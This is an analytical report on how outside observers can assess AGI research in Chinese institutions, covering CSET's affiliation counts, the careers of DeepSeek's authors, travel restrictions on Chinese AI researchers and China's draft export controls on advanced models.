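# How outsiders can assess AGI research done inside Chinese institutions

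## What Chinese AGI research is and what outsiders want to know about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Laboratories in both the United States and China name it as a goal. In China, universities, state-backed institutes and companies do this research, and foreigners see it mostly through scientific papers, official plans and the models that Chinese developers choose to release.

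In July 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which draws on 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. The report concludes that scientists and graduate students overseas support China's AGI research, but that "the bulk of it is situated in Chinese institutions". The evidence for this is affiliation, meaning the institution that an author names on a paper.

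The study examined whether Chinese scientists who said they were working toward AGI really were. Its conclusion was that the effort was genuine, a modest claim that is easy to overstate. The study was not meant to compare this research with work in other countries. A laboratory in Beijing may be doing excellent work or repeating what others did two years earlier. If most of the research took place in California or London, a foreign colleague could ask about it in person. Because it takes place in China, an outside observer (a foreign researcher, journalist or government analyst without inside access) has to rely on publicly available information. Analyzing such information is called open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software.

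### The term and its two readings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first word means "general" or "general-purpose", and the rest means "artificial intelligence". A translator can therefore read the phrase either as AGI in the sense given above or as AI that serves many purposes, which includes any good chatbot.

An earlier CSET study, *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined hundreds of Chinese documents. It argued that Chinese authors use the phrase loosely, to mean a search for more broadly capable AI that might match human intelligence, fall short of it or exceed it. Hannas and colleagues disliked the English term "AGI" because readers associate it so closely with human-like minds.

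The ambiguity matters most in official documents. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) is an English version. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced levels of AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion renminbi. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things.

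One of the plan's stated purposes was to build a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues take this to mean a lead that keeps growing, because people expect AI to help produce better versions of itself. It is less clear whether the plan's authors had AGI in mind. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites the plan's phrase about "data-driven general artificial intelligence" as evidence that they did. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers in 2017 could safely take the phrase to mean general-purpose AI.

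She reads the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, differently. The plan commits the government to exploring paths toward 通用人工智能 and, in a separate sentence, to promoting general-purpose large models (通用大模型). If the first phrase meant only general-purpose AI, the planners would hardly need both. This is decent evidence that the phrase means something more, but weak evidence of how much priority the government gives it. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* points out the cautious verb "explore", and how far Beijing seeks AGI remains in dispute.

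### The routes

Chinese researchers pursue AGI by several routes, and three of them account for most of the discussion.

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, and its developers then train it further to reason, write code and use tools. Hannas and colleagues found that such compute-intensive methods received most of the resources and attention in China, as they did elsewhere. Their examples include the research arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba, which in June 2021 announced a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and said it aimed to lead the world in AGI models.

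Brain-inspired AI (类脑) uses ideas from neuroscience. Its researchers build networks whose units fire in pulses, as neurons do, or design chips that work in a similar way. In 2017, the State Council listed brain-inspired AI among the fields in which China should achieve major breakthroughs by 2030.

Embodied AI gives a learning system a body, robotic or simulated, so that it can learn from the consequences of its own actions. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a closed loop in which a model acts on the world and learns from the response. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has a simulated version, in which Zhu Songchun's team started a virtual child, Tong Tong, in a small room with toys on a table and later moved her to an apartment and then a town. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu calls her the first AGI agent. That claim depends on accepting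 his definition of AGI as an agent that learns and grows step by step.

The routes to AGI overlap. Z.ai treats coding agents as central and has begun to invest in AI for the physical world, while Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who considers embodiment crucial, still expects large models to remain the core. An analyst must still decide which research to include, and that choice affects which institutions the analyst finds. CSET focused on modelling human cognition as a path to AGI rather than on language models, and the twelve institutions with the most papers in its collection are all universities or state institutes. An analyst who started from language models in 2026 would probably put companies at the top of the list.

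### Who does the research

The state-backed institutes include BIGAI, which was founded in 2020 and has hosted a national key laboratory for general AI since 2022, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Both publish scientific papers and statements about where the field is going. BAAI predicted that world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, would emerge in 2026 as the main path to AGI. Institutes of this kind depend on government support, so they write their public descriptions partly for officials. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by creatively interpreting the AI+ initiative, a national drive to spread AI through the economy.

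Universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organisation, supply most of the papers. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Academy's Institute of Automation head CSET's list. These are public bodies that answer to the central government, but their scientists also answer to journal editors, reviewers and grant committees. They are the easiest of the three to follow because academics are rewarded for publishing and their papers list the funding codes of their grants. Their scientists can also influence the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who thinks of AGI as machines that perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping.

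The companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and the much larger Alibaba and ByteDance. They build the Chinese systems that outsiders compare with frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date. They mainly share the models themselves, often with a technical report. Several release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The download does not include the training data or the company's financial accounts.

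Companies answer first to their owners, investors and customers, but the state is also closely involved. Under the 2017 plan, companies choose their technical direction, while the government remains responsible for planning, guidance, regulation and security. Government pressure can be uneven. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes Chinese leaders pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. The leaders had not yet pressed them in the same way over training methods, even though Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all faced accusations of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model).

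None of these boundaries is firm. In 2023 Huang Tiejun was both the head of BAAI and a vice dean at Peking University's AI institute. The search company Baidu launched one of its large language models with Pengcheng Lab, whose director was a Peking University professor. Baidu also led a national engineering laboratory. An affiliation shows where an author works, or one of several places they work, but it shows less reliably who paid for the research or decided that it should be done.

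### Four questions

People who ask how China is doing on AGI are usually asking one of four things.

1. What does China intend? The evidence is plans, speeches and company statements, and "China" here covers a great many people. Geopolitechs notes that even inside a single Chinese company there is often no shared definition of AGI, so that an executive's remarks may be a personal view.
2. What research do its institutions do? Papers and affiliations bear on this, and it is the question that CSET addressed in 2023.
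3. What can its systems do? Here an observer tests released models. A common summary is the capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and another country's best model reaching it.
4. What resources does it have? These are money, staff, chips and the training compute they make possible, that is, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which analysts count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

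An answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer another. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American developers would recognise this as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Many of them regard that as the way to AGI. Qian points out that the institute never used the term "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent. It presented the work in terms of agency and the state's AI+ adoption targets.

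An observer who searched for statements of intent would have missed this research. One who found it would still know little about capability, because the number of new designs doesn't show whether they beat the old ones. The figure of two days is also meaningful only if the number of chips in use is known.

The same gap appears at the national level. According to CSET's *Data, Algorithms and Models*, China now produces more research than the United States in over half of the prominent fields of AI. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that China's best models trail the American ones by about seven months on average. Both findings can be true because the first measures research output and the second measures model capability.

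### Who relies on the answers

In September 2026, the size of China's lag became part of an argument about how fast anyone should build AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argued that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead. In the passage that Qian quotes, the slowdown is therefore "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. How much American companies can slow under this proposal depends on the size of their lead, which people outside China have to estimate.

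Small corrections to that estimate make a large difference to the slowdown Amodei's rule allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven because American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. That lengthens the allowed slowdown by more than a quarter, though the two months are a personal guess. The article also challenges the rule. It argues that Chinese developers gain ground by following closely behind American ones, through distillation among other means, so if American companies released new models later, the Chinese would have less to learn from and the lead might hardly shrink. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and that this matters more than any lead of a few months. Amodei's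 rule depends on the answer to the third of the four questions, and Parrack's argument on the answer to the fourth.

Others use the same lead to argue for the opposite policy. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because the United States is ahead and must stay there. Officials who decide on export controls also need an estimate of the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which is a good reason to seek assessments from others as well. Some people who want a larger lead have not decided how large it should be. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead is "far ahead", nobody had a clear answer.

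Researchers who hope for cooperation need to know which Chinese scientists work on advanced AI and where they work. CSET recommended contact with these scientists on shared concerns, including safety.

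## Counting where the research is done

CSET concluded from a count of author affiliations that most Chinese AGI research takes place in Chinese institutions. For each of the 850 papers, its analysts recorded three or four authors: the first author, any second author with an equal share in the work, the corresponding author, and the last author, who often supervises. They noted up to two institutions per author, or three if one was foreign. In total, these authors claimed 2,943 affiliations with 370 different Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones.

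The analysts concluded that the research happens in China rather than abroad, and mostly in and around Beijing. Both conclusions hold up fairly well for universities. But the percentages are less reliable than they look, and readers can learn little from them about companies.

### Foreign partners

CSET counted how many papers named an institution in each foreign location, and how many institutions each location supplied.

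| Location | Papers naming it | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 9 |
| Australia | 11 | 7 |
| Singapore | 11 | 4 |
| Canada | 7 | 6 |
| Japan | 5 | 4 |
| Germany, Italy, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates | 1 each | 1 each |

The papers column adds up to 122, or 14 percent of 850. That is the maximum, because a paper with one author in London and another in Singapore appears in two rows. The minimum is 66, which would be the total if every paper that listed an institution in another foreign country also listed an American one. Between 8 and 14 percent of the papers therefore list a foreign institution.

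The institutions column adds up to 59, but the text gives 62, probably because CSET left Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft out of the tables. These multinationals have laboratories in China, and CSET treated the 13 papers from those laboratories as an intermediate category. Counting those papers as foreign would raise the ceiling to 135 papers, or 16 percent.

The count may miss some foreign partners, for two reasons. When analysts record only three or four names from a long author list, they can miss a foreign colleague in the middle. This can't matter much, because most of the papers have only three to five authors. The bigger worry is that CSET found English-language papers the hardest to collect, and those are where one would expect to find foreign co-authors. A collection with too few of them will understate the foreign share, by an amount that can't be worked out from the published numbers.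 Even if the true share were double the 14 percent ceiling, about seven in ten papers would list no foreign institution.

One person also had a large effect on the American figure. Scientists in the corpus claimed an affiliation with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) 28 times. The next most common foreign institutions, Imperial College London and the National University of Singapore, had six claims each. CSET attributes this to Zhu Songchun, who ran a UCLA centre for computer vision and robotics from 2002 to 2020 and now directs BIGAI in Beijing. One paper can produce several claims, so 28 can't simply be subtracted from 66, but a good part of the apparent American involvement in Chinese AGI research may come from Zhu's old network.

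### Beijing

Five Beijing institutions, CSET reports, account for 587 papers, "or 70 percent" of the corpus. The figure comes from adding their separate totals: 153 for Peking University, 152 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, 139 for Tsinghua University, 104 for the Academy's own university and 39 for BIGAI. (The exact result is 69 percent.)

The total of 587 counts a paper twice if it belongs to two of the five, as some papers almost certainly do. Yang Yaodong and Xu Bo are both among the ten most prolific authors in the corpus, and a single paper by either man can be counted twice. Yang works at both BIGAI and Peking University, while Xu directs the Institute of Automation and is also a dean at the Academy's university.

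The five Beijing institutions' total of 587 counts some shared papers more than once. The number of distinct papers could in principle be as low as 153, if every paper from the other four institutions also had a Peking University author, but that is implausible. A better estimate uses CSET's figure of 3.9 papers for the average Chinese institution in the corpus. Across 370 institutions, that gives about 1,443 pairings of a paper with an institution, or 1.7 Chinese institutions for each of the 850 papers. If the five Beijing institutions shared papers with one another at that rate, the 587 would fall to about 345 papers, or 41 percent of the corpus.

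That is probably too low, since many of the partners will have been outside the five. Probably between 40 and 70 percent of the papers involved at least one of them. The five also hold about 41 percent of all 1,443 pairings, a high concentration for five institutions out of 370. Double counting can't inflate this share, because it affects the numerator and the denominator equally.

More recent data from NeurIPS, perhaps the leading AI conference, show a similar pattern, although the conference doesn't focus on brain-inspired research or AGI. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), of the AI World project, reviewed every paper accepted in 2025 and identified three hubs: Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which draws on the same data, Tsinghua had the most authors, followed by Google, Peking University and the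 University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three of the four institutions at the top of CSET's list were therefore also in the top four at NeurIPS three years later.

Shanghai is the exception, with none of CSET's twelve leading institutions. This may reflect what CSET was looking for. For example, it dropped a Shanghai brain science centre because AI played only a supporting role in the centre's papers. Or AGI research in Shanghai may have grown since 2022.

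Conference counts may become harder to use. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that China overtook the United States in NeurIPS papers in 2025, and that in March 2026 the conference's organisers announced they would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. A fall in the Chinese share after such a rule would not show whether China is doing less research.

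### Work that the corpus could not contain

All 850 papers list a Chinese institution because CSET collected only papers by scientists who named one. A researcher from Wuhan who works at Stanford and publishes with American colleagues won't appear. The corpus can therefore show how often Chinese institutions work with foreign ones, but not what share of Chinese scientists work abroad.

The missing group was large in 2019, the middle of the period that CSET covered. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, with 675 authors. Among the authors who had taken their first degree in China, 56 percent were studying or working at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. Chinese institutions' share of all sampled authors then rose quickly, from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in a similar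 sample from 2022.

Whether this refutes the claim that the bulk of the research is in Chinese institutions depends on what "the research" means. If it means research by Chinese institutions, the claim is close to true by definition, and the only thing left to measure is how many foreign partners they have. If it means research by people from China, the claim was probably false for the best work in 2019. CSET plainly means research by Chinese institutions, which is the sensible choice for assessing what China can do, because an engineer from Wuhan who works for Google adds to Google's capability. But Qian gives the Chinese-origin share of top American AI researchers in 2025 as 35.7 percent, so a reader who took CSET to mean that few Chinese scientists do this work abroad would be badly misled.

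The corpus also has little on language models, because CSET focused on human cognition, and it stops at the end of 2022 apart from a few papers from early 2023. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. An analyst needs other evidence to assess the companies that now build China's strongest models, and most of the available evidence is about people.

### Who stays and who returns

The sample from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

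The 87 percent figure is about what one would have expected before relations between the two countries soured. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, in The New York Times, cites an earlier Georgetown study which found that nine in ten Chinese students who finished AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. Because the sample has only 100 people, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower than 87 percent, but a sample of that size would still have revealed an exodus.

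A simple count understates the importance of the ten who left. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to start Moonshot.

A study of researchers already in America leaves out those who never left China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing figures from The Economist, reports that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of the best Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start, though they admit the data is thin. If they are right, research can become more concentrated in China even if nobody moves back.

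### DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed evidence on a single company comes from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the affiliations of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that assembles a profile for each author. It found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had never had one outside China, and 49 had at some point had one in the United States. In 2025, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

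A 2026 update by the same two researchers for the Hoover Institution adds two more papers, the later of them DeepSeek's V4 report of April 2026, and brings the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations were available, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, little changed from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The number with any American affiliation rose to 80.

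These results differ from what CSET says about academic AGI researchers. Based on a 2020 survey, CSET expects most of them to work abroad at some stage. The difference may arise because DeepSeek's authors are younger than the most prolific authors CSET identifies, who are professors and institute directors.

The individual records cannot be trusted very far. In the 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston name three people as examples of researchers who moved from China to the United States and stayed there. Two of them, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, are among the 31 people who wrote all five DeepSeek papers. The record for Dejian Yang, a core contributor to the R1 reasoning model, runs from China through a British branch of the drug-research firm Pharmaron to a university in Sydney. The American institutions in the records include Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston and a maker of fuel cells. OpenAlex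 has probably merged these researchers with other people of the same name, although some AI engineers do have unusual careers.

OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that an author's profile can include other people's publications. Augustyn's message to OpenAlex users, *Significant errors in author information* (2026), described a record that seemed to combine an author called Miaosen Pang with a biomedical researcher. Chinese names are especially prone to this error because many names that differ in Chinese characters look the same in the Roman alphabet.

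A merged record usually adds institutions to a person's history, so it can give a foreign career to someone who never left China but can't remove a real one. Correcting this error alone should raise the share of home-grown researchers above 53.5 percent. But OpenAlex relies on publications, so it also inflates the share by counting as home-grown someone who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there. Nobody has measured which error is larger. Affiliations were also missing for a tenth of the authors in 2025 and almost a quarter in 2026. The data therefore support only a rough estimate that about half of the researchers, and perhaps well over half, are home-grown.

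The Hoover researchers also draw a conclusion that their sample can't support. In their update, they report that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and they take this as a sign that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But their sample came from the author lists of a Chinese company, where a Chinese graduate who stayed in California to work for Google had almost no chance of appearing. Measuring how many people leave requires starting with a group in America and following it forward. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that ten in a hundred left. Both numbers can be right, because few researchers leave, but those who go back are a useful part of the staff at companies like DeepSeek.

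All of this concerns where DeepSeek's researchers trained, not where they did the work. The main evidence for where they worked is that they were writing papers for a company in China, which is good evidence as long as the company's researchers are in China too.

### Laboratories abroad

Some Chinese companies employ researchers in other countries, and these companies are the hardest cases for any claim about research "inside China". Yang Yaodong was a principal research scientist at Huawei's British arm before he moved to Beijing. Horizon Robotics has offices in Beijing and Silicon Valley. CSET had earlier listed it among 20 organisations pursuing AGI, and it was one of three on that list with no papers in the corpus. At NeurIPS in 2025, KrASIA came across an employer with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing, whose recruiters spoke to candidates in English and Chinese.

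If a team at a Chinese company's laboratory in California publishes a paper, a count by location treats it as American research when the paper gives the laboratory's address, but probably as Chinese when it gives only the company's name. Sheehan and Zhuang classify institutions by where they are headquartered, so they would count the team as working for a Chinese institution whatever address the paper gives. They would also count a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution, so some of their 87 stayers could in principle be living in China. CSET put Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in a category of its own, but it mentions no such category for Chinese laboratories abroad.

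The right counting rule depends on what the analyst wants to know. An estimate of Chinese capability should include the Californian team's results, because they belong to a company in China and add to what that company can build. But the team works under American law, hires in the American job market and has former colleagues at American firms, so an outsider is much more likely to learn what it does than if it were in Beijing. In an assessment of visibility, counting the team's work as research inside China would make Chinese research look more hidden than it is.

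None of the studies above gives a figure for how much work these laboratories do. Researchers could make a rough estimate by recording the city and employer of each author listed in the main Chinese developers' technical reports, but this would not work for reports that give only the company's name.

### How firm the claim is

The claim is strong for universities and state institutes. Even on generous assumptions about what CSET missed, about seven in ten of these institutions' AGI-related papers involved no foreign institution. Conference data that other people collected for a different purpose also show that Beijing's universities are prominent. The size of Beijing's share is less certain, and "about half" would be a safer estimate than 70 percent.

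Companies' research is also likely to happen in China, but the evidence for this is different and there is less of it, mainly where the companies are located and the careers of DeepSeek's authors. DeepSeek may not be typical, since Moonshot's founder trained in the United States, and nobody has counted the companies' overseas laboratories. It would be surprising if most of a large developer's researchers worked outside China, but not very surprising if, say, a tenth did.

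The Beijing half of the claim does not hold for companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that dozens of Chinese companies can now build competitive models, compared with a handful in the United States. CSET's list might have led a reader to expect Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua. But DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which soon ranked among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

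## Why research done inside China is harder to see

When a research group moves from Los Angeles to Beijing, outsiders can still read its papers about as easily as before, but the move changes who can talk to its researchers. Much of what outsiders learn about a laboratory beyond its papers comes from people who have worked in it or with it. If the work and the staff both stay in China, most of those people are in China too, and since 2023 the Chinese authorities have made it harder for them to travel.

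That is a good argument about people but a much weaker one about models, because Chinese developers publish a lot that their American rivals do not.

### What people tell outsiders

A foreign co-author knows things that rarely reach the published paper, such as which experiments failed and what the group wants to try next. Most of the papers CSET counted listed no foreign institution, so they probably had no co-author abroad whom outsiders could ask.

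A scientist with posts in two countries can be an even better source, since colleagues in both places watch his plans develop over years. While Zhu Songchun ran his centre at UCLA, American colleagues could ask him in person where his ideas were heading. Now that he is in Beijing, they have to rely on old acquaintance or on what his institute publishes. The loss is easy to exaggerate, though, because a co-author usually sees only one project and has no duty to tell an analyst about it.

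Conferences and visits give more people a shorter look at the research. The papers are public, so the reason to attend a conference is to ask the authors what they left out. Visitors to a laboratory can also see roughly how many people work there and what they spend their time on. This channel still works fairly well for academics, because Chinese institutions have a great many papers at NeurIPS and need people to present them. Foreigners can also ask questions in China or online. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) draws on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts about why Beijing still tolerates open models.

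Hiring spreads more detailed knowledge. When engineers move between two laboratories in San Francisco, each laboratory learns roughly how the other works, and some of this reaches journalists and analysts. Engineers presumably move between laboratories in Beijing too, but the knowledge stays in China. Few of the DeepSeek authors whom Zegart and Johnston traced were at American institutions in 2025.

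Chinese laboratories probably learn more through hiring than outsiders learn about them. The few researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found moving back to China took their knowledge of American methods with them. Those who stayed in America can tell outsiders little first-hand about a company founded in 2023.

Journalists can still reach people in China whom analysts cannot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. It also quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who expected that the time between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to overseas computing power. An outsider could not have learned either from a paper. But the sources are anonymous, and the second claim is one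 person's forecast. Such sources also tend to talk about schedules and official orders, and seldom about how a model works.

In an American civil suit, each side can force the other to hand over internal documents, and some of these become public. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, for example, made years of the founders' private emails public. Litigants in China have much weaker powers to demand documents, so a lawsuit between two Chinese AI companies is unlikely to reveal as much to outsiders.

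Chinese court publications can still be useful sources on policy. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes a May 2026 roundtable of legal experts, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarized. The participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. They also proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them for domestic use.

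### Chinese restrictions since 2023

The first restriction to affect foreign analysts directly limited access to CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main collection of Chinese academic journals and theses. In March 2023, CNKI told universities abroad that it would suspend their access to parts of the collection from 1 April, including dissertations and conference proceedings. It cited China's rules on sending data abroad.

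Theses matter more than one might expect, because a doctoral student has to explain a method at length, while a conference paper is limited to a few pages. After April 2023, theses were harder to access from abroad, but readers in China could still open them, so the research was no more secret there than before.

Two other changes that year gave scientists reason to be careful with foreigners, though neither was about AI. According to Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*, Reuters reported in 2023 that civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises faced stricter limits on private trips abroad and closer scrutiny of their foreign ties. China also revised its anti-espionage law. Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* describes the revision as extending national security to data, technology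 and supply chains.

In early 2025, unnamed sources described travel restrictions on people at Chinese AI companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* relays insiders' accounts that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear how many people this affected, or whether the order came from the company or the authorities. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless they had to, though this was not a ban. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

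In May 2026 Bloomberg, again citing unnamed people, reported that certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Some engineers at private companies had already been required to tell the authorities about foreign trips. The authorities chose who needed permission based on how important they thought each person was to the country, not only on rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people needed permission.

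Nuclear scientists, executives of state firms and prominent university researchers had faced travel restrictions for years, so the May 2026 change may have made little difference to the academics who wrote most of the papers in CSET's collection. It newly affected people in private companies, which build the strongest models and where outsiders already had fewer contacts.

China's new exit rules, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. UDN's *大陸祭出入境新規 加嚴管制 915上路* sets out the main grounds in Article 4 for stopping citizens from leaving. A citizen who commits offences abroad that harm national security can lose the right to leave China for six months to three years. Officials can also stop a citizen from leaving for breaking export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links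 Export Controls to Exit Bans* finds no stated duration for this second kind of ban and no published guidance on how officials should apply it.

Some accounts of the order make it sound broader than it is. Outlook India reports that the authorities can bar people who merely possess sensitive knowledge, but the export-control ground requires a violation. China's immigration administration says the order won't restrict normal travel, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

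Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore is less reassured, and expects outsiders to learn how China uses the order only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Some bans may not become public even then. Officials must normally give a banned person written reasons, but they may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, and newspapers are unlikely to report a ban that its target hasn't heard of.

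On 28 September, two weeks after the order took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) relays the report in Korean. The report describes what agencies told individuals, and no published rule contains the requirement. A researcher whose family has to stay at home has a strong reason to come back, so the measure looks aimed more at preventing emigration than at limiting conversations. If it works, it will mostly close the hiring channel.

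Outsiders can be fairly confident that travel has become harder for senior people at Chinese AI companies, because the published order and the leaks both point that way. Outsiders can't say by how much, because the order shows what officials are allowed to do but not how often they do it, and they can't check the leaks about what officials have done.

### What became of the July talks

In July 2026 Reuters reported, from three unnamed people, that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried, the talks covered both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. One source said officials had also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national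 security law. If officials made that change, an employee who talked to a reporter about an unreleased model would run a much greater risk.

By early December the ministry had produced a draft and a temporary requirement to register exports, but no final rule. On 16 October it and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from a Chinese law firm, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions, under which exports would require a licence. Comments were due by 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

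The registration duty is already in force. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that, until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register with the ministry.

It is reasonable to infer that the draft grew out of the July talks, because the same ministry led both and says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's statement.

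The most important item for foreign observers covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. The draft would require a licence for any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found in October that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

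The third condition is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk thinks ranking high on a single narrow measure could be enough to meet it. The condition could therefore apply to nearly any model an outsider would want to compare with the frontier.

How much outsiders would lose depends on how they get at the model.

| How a foreigner gets access | Treatment of a restricted model in the draft |
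|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
| From weights or papers that are already public | Exempt |
| From a new open-source release | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |

This is much milder than the July report suggested. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online and keep what they had already downloaded. But a new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the exemption would not cover its first release, which would depend on the automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised easing as settled until the final catalogue appears.

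According to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported on 22 October, within a week of the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. This is encouraging, but two approvals are not many, and a state-run account would probably not have publicised a refusal. The longer-term worry is that a government that grants licences automatically can stop doing so for a particular model. Foreigners might then find it hard to tell whether the developer or the government had kept the model private.

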